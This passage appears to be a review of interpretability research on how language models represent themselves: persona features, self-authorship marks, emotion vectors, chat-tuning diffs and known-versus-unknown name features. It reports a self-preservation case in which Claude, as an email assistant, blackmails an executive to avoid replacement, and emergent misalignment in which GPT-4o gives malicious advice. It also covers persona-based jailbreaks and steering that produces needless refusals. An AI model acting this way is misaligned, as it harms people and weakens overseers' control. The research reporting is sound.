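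If so, a feature for "Gemma" can be active while the model is speaking as a dog, which could mean that the feature represents the network behind the character. But the fifteen features were most strongly expressed in the robot persona, which suggests that some of them respond to machines in general. The settings also differ in more than identity, since a persona replies to the user and a story character usually doesn't. And because the researchers discarded features that were about equally active in all settings, they would have missed a feature that represented the network the same way for every character.

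*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* offers a different kind of evidence that the default character has a special position. The Assistant seems to serve as a reference point even for other characters. When a pirate, dragon or Shakespeare persona judged whether it had written a text, its judgments depended on how surprising the text was to that persona compared with how surprising it was to the Assistant. Comparing against the persona that had written the text, instead of the Assistant, predicted the judgments less well.

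### Traits the assistant states about itself

A model might also store facts about itself in a special format. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026), in *Slot Machines*, looked for such a format in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They wrote prompts describing eight characters, each with one of fifteen traits, such as patient or ambitious, which the descriptions conveyed without naming. At the end of each sentence, they recorded the activation vector h in a middle layer and used it to try to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

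Their method allows a trait to have several encodings, which they call slots. Each slot k has its own classifier, with weights Wₖ, and produces fifteen scores, zₖ = Wₖᵀh. For each character, a routing layer decides how much weight αₖ to give each slot. The predicted probabilities are

p = softmax(Σ αₖzₖ)

where softmax converts scores into probabilities. All the characters share the classifiers, but each has its own routing weights. If the model encoded its own traits differently from everyone else's, the routing or the accuracy should change when it described itself.

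With third-party characters, one slot carried the trait of the character under discussion and another carried the trait of the previous character. The weights of these two slots were nearly uncorrelated (r = 0.11), so the model used different directions for the same trait.

In the version about the self, the user proposed a game in which the speakers took turns describing an imaginary character or themselves. One of the assistant's turns began "Me: I wake at dawn without alarms", and one of the user's turns was also a self-description. Neither made a detectable difference. The same slots carried the traits at the same positions, as if "me" were another name. Bogdan and Lindsey also found no special treatment in Llama 3.3 70B or the larger Qwen3-235B. They take this as evidence that these models have no special role for self-referential information.

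The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the researchers wrote the assistant's self-description and assigned its trait. Qwen had to track information from its context, and did not draw on anything it learned in training about being Qwen or about its own abilities and limits. The probe also predicted only traits. If Qwen had stored "patient" in the usual way and separately marked the patient character as itself, predicting traits would not have required the probe to detect that mark.

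Bogdan and Lindsey caution people labeling dictionary features that a feature active during the assistant's turn might describe the user, because a token can also carry information about the previous character.

### Emotions shared between speakers

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents its own character's emotions in a special way. They computed emotion vectors without using dictionary learning. They had the model write stories about 171 emotions, averaged its activations over the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed directions that accounted for much of the variation in the model's activations on emotionally neutral text.

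To compare speakers, the researchers used dialogues in which the human's and the AI assistant's emotions were chosen independently. This gave four vectors for each emotion, one for each combination of whose emotion it was and whose turn it was. The vector for the human's anger during the human's turns closely resembled the one for the assistant's anger during the assistant's turns. The two vectors for the anger of whoever was not speaking also resembled each other. But the vectors for the current speaker were nearly orthogonal to those for the other speaker. Replacing "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names produced much the same vectors.

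Claude seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker, whoever the two are. Sofroniew and colleagues found no significant representations specific to the Assistant, though they could not rule them out. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) explains that when Claude writes a story, the vectors follow the character's emotions and may return to Claude's own at the end.

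The researchers also searched for an emotional state that persists even when a speaker is hiding it or discussing something else. A classifier trained on dialogues of this kind identified the right emotion out of fifteen in 39% to 83% of cases, depending on the scenario, compared with about 7% by chance. But on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little discernible emotion, so it had probably learned quirks of the training dialogues. The researchers suggest that a persistent state, if there is one, may be nonlinear or may be stored in earlier tokens, where attention can retrieve it.

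A shared vector can still affect what the Assistant does. In one test, Claude played an email assistant that could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive. An early version of the model chose blackmail in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector, at 5% of the typical length of the activations, raised the rate to 72%, and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether such vectors represent emotions at all. It reports that averaging static word vectors, which assign each word the same numbers in every context, reproduces much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded from text. This held even after every comment containing an emotion word or a synonym was removed. The paper tests the method but not Claude itself, because the original stories are not public.

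If correct, this explanation also weakens the comparison between speakers. Angry people and angry assistants use similar words, so a vector that tracked vocabulary would look the same for both. Some other results are harder to explain this way. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised only the dose in a message about taking Tylenol, from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in late layers. The blackmail results don't depend on decoding either.

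*The Pain Axis* (2026) reports a similar pattern for harm. In its conversations, harm to the model scored +0.43 on average and the other speaker's suffering scored −0.60. When the researchers swapped the user and assistant roles, the scores were +0.45 and −0.62. They also replaced the role labels with "Speaker 1" and "Speaker 2" and gave the model different characters to play. Threats that make sense only for an AI, such as shutdown, scored 0.09 lower for characters that were not AIs. The researchers note that their main test uses activations from just before the model replies, so it can't by itself distinguish harm to the model from pain felt by whoever speaks next.

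### A mark on the assistant's own turns

The strongest evidence for something reserved for the self concerns who wrote a message. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, took 150 neutral texts and presented each one as an assistant message, a user message and a system message (the operator's instructions). The words were identical, so any difference in the activations had to come from the role. For each layer they calculated

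R = D(user, system) / ½[D(assistant, user) + D(assistant, system)]

where D is the distance between a model's activations for the same text in two roles. A low R means that the assistant version stands apart while the other two lie close together. The researchers calculated the same ratio with the user's or the system's version as the odd one out. If the assistant's ratio was the lowest of the three in at least 80% of the texts held back for testing, they counted the layer as marking the model's own messages.

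Thirteen of 25 open models had such layers beyond the first third of the network. Seven of those thirteen could also identify their own messages when asked, but none of the other twelve could. Qwen3.8-27B answered "you" with probability 0.77 for assistant messages and at most 0.07 for other messages.

Li and colleagues then edited the mark in six of the seven models that could recognize their messages. In each layer, they found the eight directions that best separated assistant messages from user messages, then replaced an assistant message's values along those directions with the values the same text had as a user message. The models almost stopped claiming the edited messages as their own. The reverse edit made them claim user messages more often, though in some cases only slightly. The models could still multiply two numbers and report the last number in the message, so the edits had not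 simply damaged them.

Chat formatting accounts for part of the effect in at least one model. Qwen's format inserts an empty reasoning block into earlier assistant messages. When the researchers removed the block, the probability that the model claimed its own messages fell from 0.79 to 0.10. When the model reasoned before answering, it still claimed 63% of them. Hiding the extra formatting tokens had much less effect in two OpenAI models.

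These findings are compatible with those of Bogdan and Lindsey, because a model could store the assistant's traits the same way it stores anyone else's and still mark which turns belong to the assistant. The models may also differ, since Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B lack the mark despite having the same architecture as Qwen3.8-27B. Li and colleagues conjecture that the mark develops in training that rewards a model for distinguishing its own records from other material.

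The mark concerns a role in the conversation. The researchers wrote the texts themselves, so a model that "recognized" one was relying on how the conversation labeled its author. They found the eight directions by comparing roles they had labeled in advance, so it is unclear whether a sparse autoencoder trained on conversations would isolate the same mark as a feature.

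## Features that appear when a model is trained as an assistant

A base model is trained on a lot of text about assistants and robots, but it isn't trained to respond as an assistant until post-training. A feature for robots in general should exist both before and after post-training, so a feature that appears or changes only when the model becomes an assistant is a better candidate for a feature about the assistant. Researchers look for such features by comparing the two versions of the model, which is called model diffing.

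Crosscoders learn one dictionary for the model before and after it is trained as an assistant. Separate dictionaries would not work well, because two dictionaries differ even for the same network, so a feature with no counterpart may be an accident of how the dictionary was trained. Sharing one dictionary reduces this problem.

### One dictionary for two models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They ran both on the same web pages and conversations and recorded the activations of a middle layer. For each token, the crosscoder takes in both activation vectors and computes a single strength fⱼ for every feature. It stores two directions per feature, uⱼ for the base model and vⱼ for the chat model, and rebuilds both sets of activations from the same strengths:

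base activations ≈ Σ fⱼuⱼ + constant

chat activations ≈ Σ fⱼvⱼ + constant

If only the chat model uses a feature, the base direction has nothing to contribute, and its length should fall to zero. A score expresses how far the feature belongs to one model:

Δⱼ = ½ [1 + (‖vⱼ‖ − ‖uⱼ‖) / max(‖vⱼ‖, ‖uⱼ‖)]

The score is 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, 1 when the base direction has length zero, and 0 when the chat direction has length zero. A feature with a base direction of length 0.2 and a chat direction of length 2 scores ½(1 + 1.8/2) = 0.95. Minder and colleagues call a feature "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9.

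### Shared features that look exclusive

The original crosscoder penalizes each feature in proportion to fⱼ(‖uⱼ‖ + ‖vⱼ‖), which can make a shared feature look exclusive in two ways.

Suppose the base model represents a concept more weakly than the chat model does. Keeping a short base direction would improve the reconstruction slightly but raise the penalty, so training can shrink the direction to zero even though both models have the concept. Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage.

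The other error, Latent Decoupling, arises because the penalty can be the same whether the dictionary represents a concept with one shared feature or splits it into two. One shared feature with a strength of 1 and two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 × (1 + 1) = 2. Splitting it into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each with a strength of 1, gives a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. The dictionary can then represent a concept common to both models as two features that each seem exclusive to one model.

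To detect both errors, the researchers scale the contribution of a feature's chat direction to best fit the base model's activations, then do the same for the chat model's. The ratio of the first scaling factor to the second is near 0 for a feature that only the chat model has and near 1 for one that both have. Of the 3,176 chat-only features the original crosscoder found, 2,132 (67%) had a ratio above 0.6.

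The remedy is BatchTopK, a different way of enforcing sparsity that drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features in each batch, about 100 per token. Splitting a concept into two features now takes up two of those places, where a shared feature would take up one. The new crosscoder found 134 chat-only features, one of them false. It also did better when the two dictionaries were compared on lists of equal length. Among the 3,176 highest-scoring features in each, 301 passed a strict cutoff of 0.2 in the new crosscoder, compared with 13 in the original.

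Minder and colleagues tested whether these features affect the chat model's behavior by adding selected features to the base model's activations and running the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of a reply, the higher-scoring half of the 3,176 features closed 50% of the gap between this hybrid's predictions and the chat model's, while the lower-scoring half closed 6%. But over whole replies, the part of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the gap as the features did, so the list of chat-only features is incomplete.

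### The chat-only features in Gemma

Several of the surviving features seem to be about the model itself. The last column gives the same ratio, computed on the part of each model's activations that the dictionary can reconstruct. A higher value means other features in the base model already carry more of the information.

| Feature | Responds to | Example (strength) | Overlap with base model |
|---|---|---|---|
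| 2138 | Questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences | "When were you scared?" (57.1); "When are people scared?" (15.7) | 0.43 |
| 58070 | Requests that leave out necessary information | | 0.38 |
| 6583 | Questions that need information the model cannot access | "What is the current Gold price?" (52.4); "What determines the current Gold price?" (0) | 0.25 |
| 20384 | Stereotypes about race, gender or nationality | "I really don't like french people!" (47.9); "How to build a bomb?" (0) | 0.25 |
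| 38009 | A refusal the model has already given | "I'm sorry I can't answer this!" in reply to "Where is Paris?" (29.1) | 0.06 |

The personal-question feature is the most suggestive because Minder and colleagues report that it responds strongly to questions about Gemma itself. But its two example questions differ in tense as well as subject, and neither asks about another specific individual, as "When was your sister scared?" would. The feature is also among the least exclusive on the list, ranking 131st of 134 by overlap.

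The gold-price questions are a better-matched pair, so the topic of gold cannot explain feature 6583. The feature could represent the model's lack of access or just mark questions about current events. Asking Gemma about an obscure eighteenth-century fact it never learned would distinguish these explanations. The Paris example suggests that feature 38009 tracks the wording of a refusal, because there was no reason to refuse.

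The same list includes features for jokes, for requests to summarize or rephrase, and for the reply length the user wants. Chat training produced or strengthened these features too, but they concern the user's request, so a feature's appearance during that training is weak evidence that it refers to the model. Some features may reflect the chat format, since 40% of the chat-only features are active mainly on the special tokens that separate turns.

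Minder and colleagues cannot tell a feature learned during chat training from an older one that the chat model has begun to use in new situations, because the crosscoder assigns each feature the same activation strength in both models.

Steering two of the refusal features changes what Gemma does. With a feature for harmful requests raised, the model responded to "How do I make cheese?" by saying it could not provide instructions and mentioning safety precautions. With feature 20384 raised to five times its usual maximum, it warned about stereotypes instead. In both cases it then explained how to make cheese. The features can produce different kinds of refusal, but they may not represent refusal itself.

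In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) trained an ordinary SAE, as an alternative to a crosscoder, on the chat activations minus the base activations. Its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with 60% for the crosscoder. They also replaced the base model's layers one after another with layers from the chat model and asked the hybrids, "Who trained you?" Early hybrids named OpenAI and ChatGPT. The model said that it was Gemma, trained by Google, only after the replacement reached layers 20 to 25. They suspect that the earlier chat layers represent only that the speaker is a chatbot, and that the base model's later layers fill in the most famous one. If so, a dictionary for layer 13 would miss the more specific identity.

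### Persona features in GPT-4o

Further training can also change the character of a model that is already an assistant. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on bad answers in one narrow area begins to give malicious answers in other areas. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features behind this change. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base version of GPT-4o and applied it to the chat model before and after the bad-advice training. They took the 1,000 features whose average activation on a set of test questions rose most, then used steering to select the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

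The most effective feature was feature 10, labeled "toxic persona". In web text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats it activates on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules, especially when they assign the model a persona. Raising the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers in the style of a comic villain, while lowering it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models. The increase in its activation perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones. Its activation rose substantially even when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although those models still scored zero for misalignment.

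Feature 10 comes from a dictionary for the base model, so it did not originate in assistant training. Wang and colleagues propose that training on bad advice amplifies the personas already in the base model that make such advice likely. On this account, the feature represents a type of speaker that the Assistant comes to resemble. After training that rewarded bad answers, some of OpenAI's reasoning models mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Those models were versions of o3-mini, but the dictionary was for GPT-4o, so the study does not show that the feature causes such statements.

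In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reported on the features whose activation had fallen most in misaligned models. The feature that fell most, numbered −1, is more active than any other on the last token before an assistant's message begins. It is also slightly active on "ChatGPT" in the system message and on "you" in user messages. Raising it brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with incoherent answers also below 1%. Lowering it in the original model made the answers whimsical but did little to make them malicious.

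OpenAI calls this the "assistant persona" feature. But it too comes from the base model's dictionary, and on web pages it responds to explanatory writing such as consumer advice. So it may represent a tone that ChatGPT uses whenever it answers. Few features are so closely tied to the assistant's turns, but a search limited to features that first appear in chat training could have missed it.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four open models. Training on harmful answers strengthened features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering with single features produced misaligned answers in up to 62% of cases. The researchers searched a million web documents for the origins of the features that caused misalignment and found recurring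 stories about villains and domination.

### An axis found by contrast

The direction in *The Assistant Axis* is not a dictionary feature. The researchers averaged a model's activations while it answered as itself, did the same while it played each of up to 275 roles, and calculated

axis = average for the default Assistant − average over the roles

Everything that differs on average between the two conditions enters this direction, including prose style. A dictionary might divide it among many features.

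Steering away from the Assistant changed what models said about themselves. When the prompt told Qwen 3 32B that it was a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered "Qwen". Under moderate steering, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience.

To find out when the axis forms, the researchers took it from chat models and used it to steer two base models as they completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering toward the Assistant end made the completions describe therapists and consultants more often and people with a religious purpose less often. The researchers conclude that the axis mostly inherits helpful human characters from the base model and later acquires associations such as being an AI. As with feature −1, much of what looks like the assistant's identity was present before assistant training.

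The axis also matters for experiments that question models about themselves, because sustained questioning may change which character is answering. All three models stayed near the Assistant end during coding conversations but moved away from it during therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. Some of the least Assistant-like replies followed messages that demanded an account of the model's inner experience or accused it of hedging. In two of the models, keeping activations from falling below a set point on the axis cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, without lowering scores on tests of ability.

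### Uncertainty and reflection in reasoning models

Reasoning models learn, through further training, to write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, searched for features behind this behavior in a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten words typical of such reasoning (the paper gives "perhaps", "however" and "alternatively" as examples of typical words) and scored features by their activity on and around the chosen words. They reviewed the 200 highest-scoring features by hand and judged that 46 tracked uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

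They then fine-tuned dictionaries on different combinations of model and text and checked how many of the 46 had a close match in each.

| Model | Text | Features present |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Ordinary | 0% |
| Reasoning | Ordinary | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 4% |
| Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 51% or 60%, depending on the order of fine-tuning |

The bottom two rows are the most informative because the text is the same and only the model differs. But even with the right model and text, the method failed to recover at least 40% of the features, so it can miss directions that are there. A feature that appears during training may therefore be a new use of an old direction. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in base Llama 3.1 8B that makes the reasoning version go back and reconsider its steps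 but has no such effect in the base model. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* likewise separates mechanisms that steering can activate in a base model from a learned rule for when to use them.

Steering with the features gave mixed results. Raising feature 61104, labeled as uncertainty, increased the number of problems solved on a mathematics competition from 16 to 20 out of 30 (53.3% to 66.7%). It also made the reasoning slightly shorter, though it would be expected to lengthen the reasoning if it makes the model doubt itself. Steering with another feature lengthened the reasoning by 14% to 21%. Of the 46 features, nine improved accuracy on a larger set of mathematics problems by at least half a percentage point, and eight lowered it by two to four points.

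Since Galichin and colleagues selected features by their activity near hedging words, the features might respond to the words alone. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of explanation in several models, using dictionaries that included Galichin's. For each model, layer and set of reasoning texts, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. For each feature, they then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate it into the web text. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features. In Galichin's dictionary, it activated 77 of 100 features chosen with hard mathematics problems and 59 of 100 chosen with more general questions. Counting only large effects, the totals were 46 and 25.

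For features that passed, a language model wrote ordinary text meant to activate them and paraphrases of reasoning meant not to activate them. None of the 248 features tested responded consistently to reasoning itself.

Ma and colleagues trace the problem to the sparsity penalty. Suppose that moments of doubt share a cue such as "wait", with strength 3, and that everything else about them varies and is spread over 100 directions at about 0.3 each. In the simplest case, a penalty of λ = 1 subtracts 0.5 from every strength and sets any strength below 0.5 to zero. This leaves the cue at 2.5 and removes most of the rest. The dictionary could therefore discard a model's representation of its uncertainty and keep the word that usually accompanies it.

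These tests concerned reasoning in general, and the researchers did not use Galichin's score to select features, so they may have missed some of the 46. Ma and colleagues also acknowledge that a feature could combine a verbal cue with something deeper.

Some evidence connects reflection to uncertainty. *ReflCtrl* (2025) examined a direction for reflection, which was not a dictionary feature, and found that it carried information about whether the model's answer would be correct. The model's predictions were also more uncertain just before it began to reflect than before other steps, across about 50,000 pairs of consecutive reasoning steps. This result is harder to attribute to hedging words, because the uncertainty came before the reflection. But hard problems make both errors and reflection more likely, so the direction could be tracking the problem's difficulty rather than the model's own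 state.

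## Features that separate known from unknown names

Whether a model knows facts about a name is easier to check than whether it is uncertain, because researchers can compare its answers with a database. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used such a comparison to look for features that separate names a model has facts about from names it doesn't. They found a "known" feature and an "unknown" feature that each worked for people, films, cities and songs, and presented the pair as possible evidence of self-knowledge. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, and by late 2026 several other researchers had repeated or challenged parts of it.

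### Sorting names by what a model can recall

The researchers took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, an open database of facts. They had Gemma 2 2B finish sentences about each one, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by". They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. They did the same with Gemma 2 9B and repeated the analysis on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

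They acknowledge that this rule misclassifies some names. A model might guess a city's country from the sound of its name, or know a player well but not the facts in the database. The rule has the advantage of sorting names by what the model can recall rather than by fame. But fame and recall usually go together, so a feature that tracked only fame would also separate the two groups well.

To find the features, Ferrando and colleagues used existing dictionaries trained on the base models and recorded which features were active on the last token of each name. In the sentence about *12 Angry Men*, the model has not yet processed "was directed by" at that token. A feature active there can represent only something general about the film or its title, not whether the model can name the director.

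### The separation score

For each type of name, the separation score of a candidate "unknown" feature is

score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A candidate "unknown" feature scores 1 if it is active on every unknown name and no known name, and 0 if it is equally common in both groups. For a candidate "known" feature, the subtraction is reversed.

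Here are invented results for two candidate "unknown" features:

| Type of name | Feature A | Feature B |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 90% − 5% = 0.85 | 60% − 8% = 0.52 |
| Films | 84% − 4% = 0.80 | 55% − 7% = 0.48 |
| Cities | 13% − 10% = 0.03 | 58% − 12% = 0.46 |
| Songs | 78% − 6% = 0.72 | 68% − 10% = 0.58 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Minimum | 0.03 | 0.46 |

Feature A has the higher average score but is nearly useless for cities. It might represent obscure entertainers and their work, which would make it a feature about the world rather than about the model. Feature B is weaker than A on the other three types but works on all four, as a feature for "I have no facts about this" should. Ferrando and colleagues therefore ranked features by their minimum score across the types, which favors B.

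They also excluded any feature active on more than 2% of random tokens from a large text collection, since such a feature could not be specific to names. Separation scores rose through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, peaked around layer 9 of 26, and then leveled off. The features that separated known from unknown names for all four types were also concentrated in the middle layers.

The researchers also tested the features on 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" feature was active on 53% of them in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. The "known" feature was active on 6%, 22% and 13.4%, respectively. The features therefore generalize to new names, although the "unknown" feature missed nearly half of the songs in the two Gemma models. Since new titles are both unfamiliar and impossible to recall facts about, the test can't show whether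 the "unknown" feature responds to unfamiliarity or to the inability to recall facts.

### Refusals and invented answers

The chat version of Gemma 2 sometimes declines to answer questions about unknown names, because Google's post-training included examples that encourage this. Ferrando and colleagues asked it 100 such questions in each setting and steered it with one feature at a time. They added the feature's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message.

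Raising the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model refuse almost every question, for all four types of name. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Raising the "known" feature reduced refusals slightly. In one example, the model normally declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the researchers raised this feature. For comparison, they measured the average refusal rate when they raised ten random features by the same amount.

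In another test, editing the model's weights so that no component could write along the direction of the "unknown" feature sharply reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and in Llama, raising the "known" feature did not reduce refusals.

The steering was very strong, with an added vector about twice as long as the residual-stream vector it was added to. The effect did not grow steadily with strength. When prompted for the birthplace of the player Leo Barnhorst, the unsteered model answered Berlin. At a strength of 200, it responded that it had no access to such information, and at 400 that it could find nothing about him. At 500, still within the range the researchers used, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 700, it output a request for the correct spelling of his name.

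Part of the near-total refusal also came from the counting method, which looked for stock phrases such as "I don't have access". In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) repeated the steering at a strength of 400 on 400 questions, using a language-model judge that counted a reply as declining only if it gave no substantive answer. By this standard, steering raised the rate of declining from 33.0% to 79.0%. Phrase matching counted 92.3% of the same steered replies as declining.

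Ferrando and colleagues also tested whether these features affect the model's answers about its own knowledge. They asked, "Are you sure you know" a given player, film, city or song, and measured how much more likely the model was to answer "Yes" than "No". Gemma 2 2B favored "Yes" even for unknown names. Raising the "unknown" feature on known names reduced this tendency, and raising the "known" feature on unknown names slightly increased it. The features can therefore influence a self-report as well as a refusal. But a model could answer this question from the name's familiarity, without checking whether it can recall anything about it.

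### How the "unknown" feature interferes with recall

The paper also partly explains how the features affect answers. When Gemma completes a sentence about a name, early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token. Later heads then copy facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one such head in layer 20 retrieves "NBA", "basketball" and "Clippers". These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones.

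A head's attention depends on a query vector q, computed at the position that is collecting information, and a key vector k, computed at the position it might collect from. The attention score is

q · k / √m

where m is the number of entries in each vector. A softmax turns the scores for all positions into shares of the head's attention. Adding a feature's direction at the name changes the name's key, and so changes its score. Suppose a name receives half of a head's attention. If its score falls by 2 and the other scores stay the same, its share drops to 12%, and the head carries much less information about it to the end of the prompt.

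Ferrando and colleagues suggest that the features act through the keys in this way. Raising the "unknown" feature reduced attention even to known names, and raising the "known" feature increased attention to unknown ones. They compared each effect with those of ten random features. The "unknown" feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. The second-best "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 9B lowered it significantly more than nine.

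The steering in these comparisons was milder than in the refusal tests. Che and Li found that a strength of 100, the one used for the Gemma models, raises the "unknown" feature in Gemma 2 2B by about 28. The highest value they saw without steering was 31.7. The attention results are therefore less likely to depend on values that the feature never takes naturally.

The order of the layers also limits what the feature can represent. The researchers found it at layer 15, while the two heads they examined most closely are in layers 18 and 20. Those heads run later, so the feature can't record that they failed to find a fact. It could predict that they will fail, or it could reflect how many facts earlier layers have already gathered at the name. It could also just mark the name as unfamiliar, and the later heads could have learned to attend less to unfamiliar names. In that case the feature would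 help control recall without representing it.

### Features that predict wrong answers

A model can recognize a name and still get a fact about it wrong, so Ferrando and colleagues ran a separate search for features that predict errors. They used chat models and removed every question the model declined to answer. They recorded features on the word "model" in the marker that opens the model's turn, by which point the model has processed the whole question.

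For each feature, they took the difference between its average activation before right answers and its average before wrong ones, then divided it by the standard error of that difference. As before, they ranked features by their weakest result across types of name. They left out basketball players for Gemma 2B, an older and smaller model than Gemma 2 2B, because it declined to answer nearly all questions about them.

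The best feature in Gemma 2B predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher value than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Similar features appear in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

The texts that activate the Gemma 2B feature most strongly are news reports. In one, the cause of a fire "remains under investigation", and in another, officials have not disclosed a man's condition. It is the police or the public who lack the information in these texts, so the feature seems to represent the general concept of something unknown. The model may apply this concept to its own situation just before it answers badly. The feature might also respond to obscure names or difficult kinds of question. If so, a classifier that saw only the prompt could predict errors about as well.

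Later results suggest that predicting errors is harder than recognizing names. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied four sizes of Bielik, a family of Polish language models. Simple measures of activation concentration separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, but for questions about famous athletes, they predicted errors no better than the spread of the model's probabilities for its first word. A trained probe did better in the largest model, but its results varied with the model and the standard used to judge correctness. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) similarly concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true.

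### Familiar names and recallable facts

Ferrando and colleagues write that their features suggest models might have self-knowledge, meaning internal representations of their own capabilities. The abstract of *Do I Know This Entity?* on the conference website makes a stronger claim: "This shows that models can have self-knowledge". Both claims hold only if the features track whether the model can recall facts about a name, not just whether it has often seen the name.

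The examples in the paper fit both readings of the "unknown" feature, that it tracks a failure to recall facts or that it tracks unfamiliar names. The feature is active on "Michael Joordan", the made-up film "20 Angry Men" and the made-up Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". A model has learned no facts under these names, but it has also rarely, if ever, seen them. "Joordan" could help to show which reading is right, because people would take it for a typo and still recall the basketball player. If Gemma can answer questions about "Michael Joordan" while the feature is active, then the feature tracks the unfamiliar spelling rather than a failure to recall.

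The feature is also active in sentences that contain no question or request, such as "I just watched the movie 20 Angry Men", so its main meaning is probably not that the model should decline to answer next.

The researchers tested one alternative explanation, that the features respond to tokens the model finds hard to predict. On a large sample of web text, the correlation between the features' activation and the probability of the current token did not exceed 0.07 in any of the three models. This is evidence against a simple response to surprising tokens, but it is weaker evidence about familiarity, which is a property of the whole name. For example, "Wilson" and "Brown" are both common, but the model has no reason to associate the combination with a basketball player.

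Che and Li tested Gemma 2 2B on 500 pairs of common and rare names for the same thing, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation, BFP4F. A model may have stored facts about the game but fail to retrieve them from the abbreviation. Using the common name raised the accuracy of the model's answers by 11.2 percentage points and also raised the value of the "known" feature. Copying that value from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt changed accuracy by −0.2 points, while copying the whole residual-stream vector from the same position raised it by 10.6 points. The vector therefore contained the useful information, but the "known" feature did not carry it.

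In Brzezinka's study of Bielik models, larger models answered questions about famous athletes more reliably, but even the smallest model distinguished famous names from obscure ones. The study used 42 famous names, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones in each of four categories. The activation measures separated famous names from obscure ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96 at every model size. The number of famous athletes about whom all five sampled answers were correct rose from 0 of 42 in the smallest model to 2, 10 and 19 in the larger ones. Under a more lenient standard, it rose from 6 to 16, 24 and 33. If the signal represented reliable recall rather than familiarity, it should have been much weaker in the smallest model. However, the study measured whole activation vectors, so a feature for recall could still exist alongside the broader signal.

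Some information about familiarity is present before the model computes anything. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared questions about real things with questions about invented ones, such as the country Norlandia. The length of the input vector for the name's token alone classified 83% of the questions correctly. That vector is the same wherever the token appears, so the model can't have tried to recall any facts at that stage. A probe on the residual stream made no errors from layer 5 onward, but many of the invented names looked invented, so the probe may have relied partly on spelling.

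The signal can't depend only on spelling, because it changes with a model's training. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) tested 1,200 real Polish names of varying popularity and 240 invented ones. In models trained heavily on Polish text, a probe's familiarity score rose with the number of views of each name's Wikipedia page. Further training on Polish raised the correlation from 0.193 to 0.359 in a model based on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 0.102 to 0.277 in one based on Mistral NeMo. The names were the same before and after, so the increase must come from what the models learned. But training on more Polish text increases both a model's familiarity with Polish names and its knowledge about them, so the increase doesn't show which of the two the probe measures.

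Some evidence also suggests that the signal reflects more than popularity. In two of the models, the familiarity score still helped predict errors after Brzezinka accounted for page views and the type of name. Part of the signal may therefore track knowledge, though most of the evidence so far fits familiarity at least as well.

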